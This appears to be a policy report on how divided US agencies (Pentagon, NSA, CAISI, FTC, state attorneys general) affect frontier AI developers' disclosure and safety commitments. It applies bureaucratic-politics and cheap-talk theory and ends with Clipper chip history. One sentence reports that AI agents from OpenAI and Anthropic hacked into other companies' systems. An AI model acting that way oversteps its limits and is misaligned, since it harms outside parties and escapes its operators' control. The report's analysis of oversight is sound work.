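# How Divided Government Agencies Affect AI Developers' Cooperation on Safety and Security

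## The agencies, the developers and what they exchange

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. No single US body oversees these companies. One agency may buy a developer's models while another tests them and a third bars the models from its contracts, and state attorneys general can sue over harm the models cause. What a developer tells one of these bodies, and what it promises about safety, can affect its dealings with the others.

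Anthropic's dealings with Washington in late September 2026 illustrate the government's divisions. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep the company out of military contracts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Four days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump at the White House, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start".

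Trump backed both acts, having ordered every federal agency in February to stop using Anthropic's products. But the acts had different purposes, since Pentagon officials doubted a supplier's reliability in wartime, while the White House wanted the leading firms' names on a single document. It is unclear whether a developer that receives such signals together will tell the government more or less, and whether it will keep its promises.

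### Who holds which power

The fullest list of the federal bodies is in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices. Many of the roles it lists come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed that month. The order's central term is "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

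| Body | Power over a developer | Main interest, judging by its mission |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (Department of Defense, also called the Department of War) | Buys models for the military; can exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk | Freedom to use models for any lawful military purpose |
| National Security Agency (NSA), inside the Pentagon | Its director decides which models are covered frontier models | Early knowledge of what models can do in hacking; protecting models from theft |
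| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI testing centre, CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Test models under voluntary agreements and write standards; cannot block a release | Reliable measurement of dangerous capabilities |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Issues binding cyber-defence directives to civilian agencies, though not to developers | Tools and warnings for agencies, hospitals and utilities |
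| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House | Coordinates agencies and advises on nearly every step of the order | One federal policy on cyber risk |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the testing framework | The security of banks and payments |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Arranges purchases for civilian agencies; can withdraw a product from them | Usable software that agencies have clearance to run |
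| Justice Department | Prosecutes crimes, including hacking; defends agencies in court | Enforcing criminal law and winning the government's cases |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigates and sues over unfair or deceptive business practices | Honest dealing with consumers |
| State attorneys general | Sue under their own states' laws | Protecting their states' residents |

The NSA, listed in the table, is part of the Pentagon, which makes it harder to treat the Pentagon as having a single position. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. But the Pentagon also excluded Anthropic, so a developer that wants a good working relationship with the NSA may be in court with the Pentagon.

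The Commerce Department is similarly split between CAISI, which relies on developers' goodwill, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs compulsory export controls. Horizon noted that in June 2026 Commerce used those controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, whereas earlier controls had mostly covered chips and chipmaking equipment.

The agencies' authority also does not match their capacity well. ONCD reportedly led much of the order's drafting with a staff of a few dozen. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in a year. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader.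 In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A developer that confides in one office therefore has to guess who will run it and who will read its files a year later.

The FTC has less direct influence over developers. If a company tells the public that it tests every model and then does not, the commission can treat the broken promise as deception, even though no agency negotiated it. It is unclear how strictly the commission will enforce such promises, because the administration's 2025 plan for AI included a review of FTC actions, according to the entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

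### What passes between them

Information sharing means that a developer gives the government something about a model that the public does not have, such as test results, reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, or access to the model itself. Developers also make commitments, which are stated promises about testing, safeguards, release conditions or audits.

Access before release lets officials test a system themselves instead of relying on the company's description. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Executive Order 14409 adds a window of access of up to 30 days before the developer gives the model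 to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so officials may see a model well before its public launch.

Developers and government agencies share test results with each other. Developers publish some of their results in system cards, which describe how a model performs and where it fails, but keep others private, such as detailed records of attempts to make a model misbehave. The order provides for sharing classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a firm that submits a model has no guarantee of seeing everything the testers found.

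The military also runs tests as a customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this works for Claude, Anthropic's main model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new version before operational use, and Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see what military users type into it. If the model fails there, Anthropic will learn of it only from the customer.

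Vulnerability reports and incident reports are easy to confuse. A vulnerability report describes a flaw that a model or a researcher has found in software, often somebody else's. The Treasury clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for these flaws, confirm them and set priorities for patches. An incident report describes something the developer's own model did. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The order contains no comparable channel for incident reports, although they may be more useful to officials who want to know whether developers can control their models.

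Commitments differ in legal force. The September accord is a pledge by its signatories to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking in unintended ways. A promise in a contract binds the parties, and breaking a promise that a statute requires brings whatever penalties the statute sets. A contract can also include a use restriction, in which the customer, even a government, promises not to use the developer's model in certain ways. Anthropic placed such restrictions on the military, and the District Court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

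### Why most sharing is voluntary

An executive order directs federal agencies. A president can impose duties on private companies only with power that Congress has granted, and Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. The Congressional Research Service lists bills that would require this.

The administration also chose to keep the terms voluntary. An earlier draft of the order contained a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The final text states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Voluntary terms let developers release quickly and let the government change its tests without a dispute over rule-making.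 They also leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the danger. Outsiders have little way to judge which of these problems applies. When the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

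Developers take part in testing voluntarily, but little else in their dealings with the government is voluntary. Officials outside the testing channel can compel them to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without restrictions. A developer considering a request from CAISI knows that other parts of the government have such powers.

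### What a developer risks by sharing

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. Officials who examine a model may ask about its architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break it, all of which would be valuable to a rival. Storing these details in federal systems also makes those systems more attractive to spies and thieves. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, but under its closing section it creates no right that a company could enforce against the United States. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or on general law.

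Candid written records can also become evidence in court. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* reports that system cards have become central to the argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit, and that lawyers on both sides of such cases use them to establish what a company knew and when. A careful record may help a defendant by showing that its safeguards were adequate, but it can also show that the company knew of a weakness and released the model anyway. An unpublished incident report would reveal even more if a plaintiff obtained it.

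Developers also have reason to worry about prosecution. The same order that invites them to open their models directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through AI agents. Hacking crimes generally require intent, so a company is unlikely to have committed one if its own model breaks into a computer by accident. Even so, a cautious lawyer would hesitate to hand over logs of the incident. The order has no safe harbour, a legal promise that the government will not use safety information to punish the firm that provided it.

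Developers also risk losing contracts over what they tell agencies. In a private negotiation in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon could call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the company's limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael later cited this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, and it became part of the case for excluding the firm. The District Court read the remark as an offer of flexibility. Michael's reading has some force, however, because a commander who must call a supplier during an operation depends on that supplier's answer.

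Leaks can do similar damage even when a developer shares nothing. A news site published an internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying. Government lawyers relied on the memo in court, although it had played no part in the original decision.

Sharing information may also bring a developer help with security, a say in who receives early access to its model, and a reputation for seriousness that makes the next contract easier to win. Whether those gains outweigh the risks depends on which bodies end up with the information.

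### Courting, restricting and suing

A public body courts a developer when it seeks the firm's models, advice or signature on an agreement, and restricts the developer when it limits what the firm may sell, release or supply. Suing refers to a lawsuit between them, whichever side files it.

The Department of War courted Anthropic, restricted it and fought it in court during the same spring. On 4 March 2026 the company received Hegseth's letter designating it a supply-chain risk. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By mid-April, according to news reports that the District Court cited, the department's NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

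### Fragmentation and its near neighbours

Government is fragmented when several public bodies hold separate powers over the same firm or problem and no one can bind them all in practice. A president formally commands most federal agencies, and sometimes they comply. When Trump told every agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, the GSA suspended the company's models at once, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury followed within a week. During those days Anthropic was in a dispute with a united government, and rivalry between agencies explains little of what happened. By April the government was closer to fragmentation, with the Office of Management and Budget reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos.

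The President has no authority over state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, and cannot order them to drop a suit. Congress can preempt, or override, the state law behind a suit. The White House has proposed preempting state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but the proposal is not law. The federal-state division therefore needs a different remedy from a dispute between two federal agencies, which a president could in principle settle by directive.

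Disagreement between judges is separate from disagreement between agencies. In August a district judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic, and in September the appeals court in Washington upheld another that rested on a different statute. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The same three questions apply to any conflict of this kind: what information moved and to whom, what the firm promised and whether it kept the promise, and what ended or prolonged the conflict between agencies. The recipient matters because the NSA's secret examination of a model may do nothing to help a hospital patch its computers. Openly withdrawing a promise under pressure is also different from quietly breaking it. A conflict between agencies can end because a court rules, a president takes a side, or the agency that objected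 finds that it needs the product.

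## What theories of bureaucratic politics and disclosure predict

Theories of bureaucratic politics try to explain why one government can act in several ways at once. Theories of disclosure try to explain when someone with private information will share it with listeners who want different things. Political scientists developed the first mostly to study foreign policy, and economists developed the second mostly to study firms, so both need some adapting before they apply to AI developers.

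### Allison's three models

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out three ways to explain what a government does. He applied all three to the US decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962 after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. He published a shorter version of the paper as a journal article in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

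Model I, the rational actor model, treats the government as a single person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. On this view, President Kennedy chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any clash would have come at sea near the United States, where American forces were strongest.

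Model II, organisational process, describes the government as a loose alliance of organisations that carry out practised routines. Leaders can choose among the routines but cannot quickly create new ones. When Kennedy's advisers wanted to consider a small air strike on only the missile sites, the Air Force adapted an existing plan for a massive attack and offered about 500 sorties. Its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not promise to destroy more than 90 per cent of them. Closer study later showed that moving a missile took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

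Model III, governmental politics, explains the same choice as the result of bargaining among officials. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara feared nuclear war, and Robert Kennedy did not want his brother, the president, to order a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. With the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen, they formed a coalition of the advisers the president trusted most. Allison summed up how officials' jobs shape their opinions with a saying he credited to Don K. Price: "where you stand depends on where you sit". He also stressed "action-channels", the regular routes by which an issue reaches a decision, because they determine who takes part and with what advantages.

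In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, combined Models II and III into one account, in which officials bargain within the limits of their organisations' routines. According to Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), writers in this school thought agencies defend their budgets, autonomy, staff morale and scope of work.

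Allison did not write about agencies that disagree over a supplier, but each of his models implies an answer.

| Model | Why agencies treat the supplier differently | What happens to the information it shares | What ends the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rational actor | The leadership presses the supplier for better terms while keeping access to its product | What one agency knows, the others soon know | The leadership gets its terms or gives up on them |
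| II. Organisational process | Each agency applies its own rules and nobody compares the results | Reports stay in the office whose routine produced them | A conspicuous failure or a long budget squeeze forces new routines |
| III. Governmental politics | Officials with different missions win different rounds | Officials pass on what helps their side and hold back the rest | A stronger coalition forms, or the president takes a side |

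Models II and III both allow for the Pentagon excluding a company while the NSA, part of the same department, deploys that company's AI model. Model III fits better if officials knew about the contradiction and fought over it, and Model II fits better if the two offices simply followed separate procedures. A developer would want to know which it faces, since a report is fairly safe if it is filed and forgotten but much less safe with an official looking for evidence to use in such a fight.

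### Who is responsible when agencies clash

Stephen Krasner, also a political scientist, thought this approach gave presidents an excuse. A president appoints agency heads, decides whose advice to hear, influences budgets, and can move tasks between agencies and dismiss officials who defy him. Krasner argued that if agencies work against each other, the president either wants them to or has not paid attention. He also thought that blaming the bureaucracy endangered democracy, because voters can hold a president to account only if the president is responsible for what the government does.

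Krasner also disputed Allison's evidence. McNamara ran the Defense Department but argued for restraint, which is not the position Allison's theory would predict for someone in his job. Allison had blamed a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba largely on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly the plane. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrel and the rest to engine failure and bad weather.

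Krasner accepted, however, that agencies may pursue their own aims when a president is not interested, and he found Allison more convincing on how the government carries out decisions than on how it makes them. For example, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, and Allison found signs that the ships had stayed where they were. Even a president who gives most of his time to a crisis may not control it, and few disputes over AI suppliers will get that much attention.

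Bendor and Hammond (1992) partly answer Krasner in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They asked why a president would ever need to bargain with people he can dismiss, and found two reasons in the literature. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or they may know things the president does not. The second reason is likely to be strong in AI, where few people in the White House could check a classified assessment of a model's hacking ability. Krasner's argument also does not apply to state attorneys general, whom the president does not control.

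Bendor and Hammond criticized the models themselves more harshly. They sorted theories of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, and whether decision-makers share goals, are perfectly rational, and have complete information. Allison's text is so vague on these points that Models II and III can fit in the same category. Model III also includes so many influences, down to each official's personality, that it is hard to think of an outcome it would rule out.

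The critique's distinction between goals and beliefs is its most useful part here. Officials who want the same thing may still disagree about how to get it. Suppose that Pentagon lawyers and NSA analysts both want reliable models for the military, but disagree about whether a certain supplier would cut off service in wartime. Evidence about the supplier's technical controls could settle that argument. If the lawyers instead want to establish that no supplier may set terms for the military, evidence about this supplier will not change their position, and only a bargain or an order will. Disclosure can therefore help a developer when agencies disagree about facts, but not when they disagree about goals.

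Reorganisation may not help much either. Bendor and Hammond cited Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget, which argued that regrouping the armed services into new commands would turn some disputes between services into disputes inside a command, and some disputes inside a service into disputes between commands. The disputes would continue, but different people would decide them. A single department for AI would probably have the same effect on disputes between testers and buyers.

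Allison revised his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999 and renamed Model II "organizational behavior". The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved. The 1969 article contains a better defence of the models. In it, Allison called them preliminary and partial and suggested that they complement one another, with Model I describing the pressures on a government and the other two describing its internal workings. Read this way, the models help an investigator decide what to look for in a conflict between agencies, and a failed prediction counts against a particular explanation of the case without refuting the framework.

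### When overlap helps

Fragmentation can also be useful. Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, argued in 1969 that duplication in government can work like a backup system in an aircraft, which looks wasteful until the main system fails. Bendor and Hammond calculate that if n teams work independently and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The US Navy applied this principle to the Polaris missile by having several teams work separately on the same essential component.

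The formula also applies to testing. If one agency has a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, two independent agencies have an 84 per cent chance between them, and three have about 94 per cent. But this gain depends largely on independence, because two agencies that run the same tests, or that both rely on the developer's own account of the model, will tend to miss the same flaws.

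Jacob Gersen, a law professor, made a related case about overlapping jurisdiction in 2006. He argued that Congress may deliberately give two agencies the same job because competing agencies have more reason to gather information and each can expose the other's neglect. This argument supports having both CAISI and the NSA examine models, even if developers find the overlap tiresome.

Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in 2012 that shared authority works well only when agencies coordinate. Congress often has good reasons to divide authority, so Freeman and Rossi looked for ways to manage the overlap without merging agencies. Agencies can consult one another, sign agreements about who does what, or write rules jointly, and the White House can supervise the process. Agreements between agencies would spare a developer from answering the same question for several of them and could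 stop them from making incompatible demands.

But coordination also means that agencies share information about developers. An agreement that lets CAISI pass its findings to the Pentagon will help the Pentagon understand a model, but it will also show a developer's admissions to officials who can exclude that developer from contracts. Whether coordination encourages candour depends on what the receiving agency may do with a report.

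### What fragmentation costs firms

*Regulatory Fragmentation*, by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), provides the best evidence on how fragmentation affects companies in general. They call regulation fragmented when several federal agencies oversee a single issue, and they measured fragmentation using the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices.

According to a 2026 summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, they identified 100 topics in all the proposed rules, final rules and notices from 1994 to 2019, using a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then estimated each company's exposure to each topic and combined this with the topic's spread across agencies. A company scores high if many agencies share responsibility for the subjects that matter to its business. The public dataset, also called *Regulatory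 Fragmentation*, records the quantity of relevant regulation separately, which helps distinguish a firm with many regulators from a firm with many rules.

Greater regulatory fragmentation was associated with higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. It discouraged new firms from entering an industry and made small firms more likely to leave. Kalmenovitz and colleagues attributed some of the harm to redundancy, where agencies ask for the same thing twice, but more of it to inconsistency between agencies. According to Drexel LeBow, the business school where Michelle Lowry teaches, the pattern is consistent with firms having to hire extra staff to meet the requirements. A separate study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, found that fragmentation prevented marginal takeovers. The researchers argue that the structure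 of regulation matters more than its volume.

The finding about inconsistency is relevant to AI developers, who may have to meet one agency's demand for tight safeguards and another's for unrestricted use. It also suggests that a fragmented government favours large developers, which can afford a separate team for each agency.

The measure is of little use for studying voluntary safety cooperation. It counts agencies that publish rules and notices on a topic, so it misses private calls from Pentagon officials, informal requests for model access and state lawsuits. It also leaves out privately held developers, because it covers only companies that file reports with federal securities regulators, and its data end in 2019, before the current generation of models. Most importantly, its outcomes are financial. A company with high compliance costs may tell the government less because its staff are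 busy, or more because it has hired people to answer officials. The study was not designed to distinguish these cases and cannot do so.

### One message, two listeners

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, come closer to the developer's problem. "Cheap talk" is a claim that takes no money or effort to make, that nobody can verify and that does not bind the speaker. They ask when a listener can believe such a claim, and how the answer changes when a second listener also hears it.

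In their model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each of two listeners wants to match her action to the truth. Suppose the speaker is a developer that knows whether its AI model has a serious flaw, and the listeners are a testing agency and a punishing agency. When there is a flaw, let v₁ be what the developer gains if the tester believes there is one rather than none. When there is no flaw, let v₂ be what it gains if the tester believes there is none rather than one. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same quantities for the punisher. A negative value means the developer would do better to mislead that listener in that situation.

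The tester can believe what the developer says in private only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. If v₁ were negative, a developer with a flawed model would claim that it was sound. Every developer would then make the same claim, so the tester would learn nothing from it. The same condition applies to w₁ and w₂ when the developer speaks privately to the punisher. When the developer speaks to both at once, only the totals matter, so honesty requires that neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative.

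Farrell and Gibbons named five possible outcomes. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate them.

| Outcome | Tester (v₁, v₂) | Punisher (w₁, w₂) | Totals | Where the developer's word is believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | With either agency alone, and with both together |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, 1 | 2, 4 | With the tester alone, and with both together |
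| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only with both together |
| Subversion | 3, 3 | −5, 1 | −2, 4 | Only with the tester alone |
| No communication | −1, 1 | −2, 1 | −3, 2 | Nowhere |

Under one-sided discipline, the developer has a small reason to hide a flaw from the punisher but a larger reason to tell the tester. Because both agencies hear the same public statement, the developer admits the flaw, and the punisher learns something it could not have learned in private. Under subversion, the developer fears the punisher so much that it will not admit a flaw publicly, so the tester loses information it would have received in private. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

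Mutual discipline is more surprising, because neither listener could trust what the speaker said in private. Their example is a firm that wants its bond-rater to think profits are high and its union to think they are low. Each would be right to doubt a figure the firm gave it privately, but both hear a public figure, so the firm may report its profits truthfully. A developer could be in the same position if it wants a security agency to take its model's dangers seriously enough to offer help, and wants a purchasing agency to think the model is safe. Each agency should then give more weight to what the developer says in front of the other.

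Even when honest public talk is possible, a speaker may prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other candidate leaves, but if the boss keeps the choice secret, both may stay. A developer may likewise keep quiet if the security agency already offers help as a precaution and the buyer already buys. The results also depend on the model having only two possible situations. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three and identifies cases where a speaker can inform the listeners in private but cannot credibly tell them anything together.

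Much of what developers give the government is not cheap talk, because officials with access to an AI model can test claims about it, and the FTC may bring a case over a false public promise. Farrell and Gibbons also left out reputation, which should matter to a company that will deal with the same agencies for years. Their model fits best where officials have to take a developer's word, for instance about what its staff knew before a release or how it would respond to an emergency request.

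### A worked example

Farrell and Gibbons assume that a private conversation stays private, but a government tester can pass a report on, willingly or under orders. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect of that risk.

Suppose a firm gains b = 3 by telling a testing agency about a flaw, perhaps through expert help with a fix. If a punishing agency learns of the flaw, the firm loses L = 20. Let p be the chance that the testing agency passes the report on to the punishing agency. The firm tells the testing agency if b is greater than pL.

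With one punishing agency and p = 0.10, the expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2. This is less than 3, so the firm tells. If a second punishing agency has an independent 0.10 chance of learning about the flaw, the chance that at least one learns is 1 − 0.90² = 0.19, and the expected loss rises to 0.19 × 20 = 3.8. This is more than 3, so the firm stays silent, although neither the tester nor the first punishing agency has changed its behaviour.

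This applies Landau's redundancy formula to the firm's risk of punishment. Adding independent agencies makes it more likely that one of them catches a flaw, but also that a report reaches one that will punish the firm. The firm reports only if the probability of reaching a punishing agency is below p = b/L = 0.15. With two such agencies, each one's chance of receiving the report would have to be below about 0.078.

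The number of agencies matters less than the number of separate routes to punishment. The example assumes that the firm loses 20 only once, however many agencies find out. If each agency could impose the full loss separately, the expected loss would be 4. But if both agencies would learn about the flaw from the same leaked file, the second would add nothing to p, and the firm would still disclose the flaw as long as the penalty did not double.

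Hiding a flaw may also be risky. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the flaw, and F the penalty for having hidden it. The firm now reports the flaw if b + dF is greater than pL. With d = 0.10 and F = 20, the left side is 3 + 2 = 5 and the right side is 3.8, so the firm reports even with two punishing agencies.

A friendly agency can get the same result by protecting the firm. It might vouch for the firm's good faith, or offer a safe harbour, as aviation regulators do for some pilots who report their own mistakes. If its support halves the loss to 10, the expected loss with two punishing agencies falls to 1.9 and the firm discloses. Cutting the loss by a little over a fifth would be enough to make the firm disclose.

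| Situation | Benefit of telling | Expected loss from telling | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One punishing agency | 3 | 2 | Tells |
| Two independent punishing agencies | 3 | 3.8 | Stays silent |
| Two, with a penalty for hiding the flaw | 5 | 3.8 | Tells |
| Two, with a friendly agency that halves the loss | 3 | 1.9 | Tells |

Each remedy has a weakness that the arithmetic does not account for. A penalty for silence gives a firm a reason not to look for flaws, because it can't be punished for concealing a flaw it never found. Protection works only if the firm trusts it, and a promise from one office gives little protection if another office can ignore it or if the official who made it leaves.

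### Four rival predictions

These theories suggest four different things that a developer might do when agencies start to disagree about it.

A developer may stop volunteering information. This response is most likely if reports pass easily between agencies, no one can offer the developer protection, and hidden flaws rarely come to light. The signs would be fewer voluntary reports, refusals of access, and vaguer public promises after one agency has begun to punish the developer. Withholding is hard to observe from outside, and a developer may also publish less to keep secrets from its competitors, so the timing of the change is important evidence.

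A developer may share selectively, telling the friendliest agency a great deal and the others only what is public. Subversion produces this pattern when a private channel exists. The government as a whole then appears well informed, but the agency that most needs a particular warning never receives it. The developer might also make stronger commitments to its preferred agency than to the others, and keep them more reliably.

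A developer can play agencies off against each other when they compete for access to the same AI model. It could offer one agency early access in return for help against another, or submit its model to whichever tester asks for least. This is plausible under Allison's Model III, because a developer with something to offer can join the bargaining. Selective sharing may look similar from outside, but a developer playing agencies off against each other attaches conditions to what it shares and changes its offers as the agencies' positions change.

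Conflict may instead lead a developer to share more. A firm under attack from one agency has a stronger reason to seek allies elsewhere, and candour is one way to win them. It may give testers more access than they asked for, accept outside audits or publish results that it used to keep private. This prediction would fail if disclosure rose only where the law began to require it, or if the developer was planning the same disclosures before the conflict began.

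## Encryption policy from the Clipper chip to the San Bernardino iPhone

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. US agencies have long wanted different things from it. The NSA breaks foreign codes but designs codes to protect American secrets. The FBI wants to read suspects' messages when a court allows it, and the Commerce Department wants American software to sell abroad. Companies that made encryption products had to deal with all three, and during the 1990s most resisted the government's requests. The agencies' conflicting aims may have caused that resistance, or the companies and their customers may have just disliked the policy.

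### NIST and the NSA

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the NSA's director in charge of the security of US information systems. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection of documents from the privacy group EPIC, includes an internal memo in which the NSA admits that it had "engineered" the directive. Congress objected to a military agency having this role over civilian data, and in 1987 it passed the Computer Security Act. The act gave the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, the job of writing standards for sensitive but unclassified federal information. NIST could ask the NSA for technical advice.

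In March 1989 the NSA's director and NIST's acting director signed a memorandum of understanding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). It created a working group, with three people from each agency, to review planned security techniques before they became public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go to the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved.

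In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989), an official at Congress's audit agency, warned a House subcommittee that these terms gave the NSA more than the consulting role Congress had intended. Socolar pointed out that the NSA could delay a project NIST wanted, and that a president might block a standard before Congress heard about it. NIST replied that the review covered only new research projects and gave the NSA no power over finished standards. Socolar noted that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce and accepted that NIST might still exercise firm control in practice, but NIST's next major encryption standard came from the NSA.

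### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. The NSA designed the chip and its secret encryption algorithm, Skipjack, in cooperation with the Justice Department, the FBI and NIST.

Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts. NIST would hold one part and the Treasury the other, so neither could unlock a call alone. During a call, the chip transmitted a short block of data containing its identifier and an encrypted copy of the call's key, which only the chip's permanent key could decrypt. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the identifier, collect both parts of the permanent key and decrypt the conversation.

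The administration wanted Clipper because strong encryption was becoming cheap, and a classified FBI report in 1992 had warned that its unregulated use would give criminals an "electronic sanctuary". Clipper offered citizens stronger protection than the existing federal standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), while still allowing court-authorized wiretaps. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, dismissed the reasoning of critics who wanted to make wiretapping impossible as the revenge of people who had missed Woodstock because of "too much trig homework". *Wired* published his reply in June 1994, and an MIT course page, *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, reproduces part of it.

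AT&T agreed to put the Clipper chip in its Telephone Security Device, a box that connected to an ordinary phone and scrambled its calls. It had planned to use DES, an encryption standard without escrow. The government offered to buy the device, and planned to pay for some escrow equipment with assets the Justice Department had seized. AT&T built the Clipper version as promised, but few private customers bought it.

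NIST asked for comments before adopting the system as a federal standard. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts responses from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the companies and individuals opposed the standard. Their number overstates how many people had reached that view independently, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded about three-quarters of their comments. But the objections were specific:

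- Two hundred individuals and five industry organisations wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption.
- Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret algorithm, which outsiders could not check for flaws.
- Ten industry organisations, 199 individuals and one federal body feared for individual rights, and some of them doubted that the government could act as an independent holder of keys.
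- Nineteen industry organisations, 213 individuals and seven federal organisations complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work.

Only twelve individuals questioned the NSA's role in designing the standard, so few people objected specifically to a spy agency doing NIST's work. Many more would probably have objected to the chip whichever agency had designed it.

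NIST answered that use of the standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies, and that the administration would not propose new laws limiting encryption. It defended keeping the algorithm secret on the grounds that publishing it would let anyone build a device with the same strong protection but no escrow. Its reply about the escrow system was weaker. Because the Attorney General chose the key-holders and reviewed the rules for releasing keys, NIST treated these matters as outside the scope of its standard. As a result, nobody could comment on the whole system at once, even though companies and customers had to decide whether to trust all of it.

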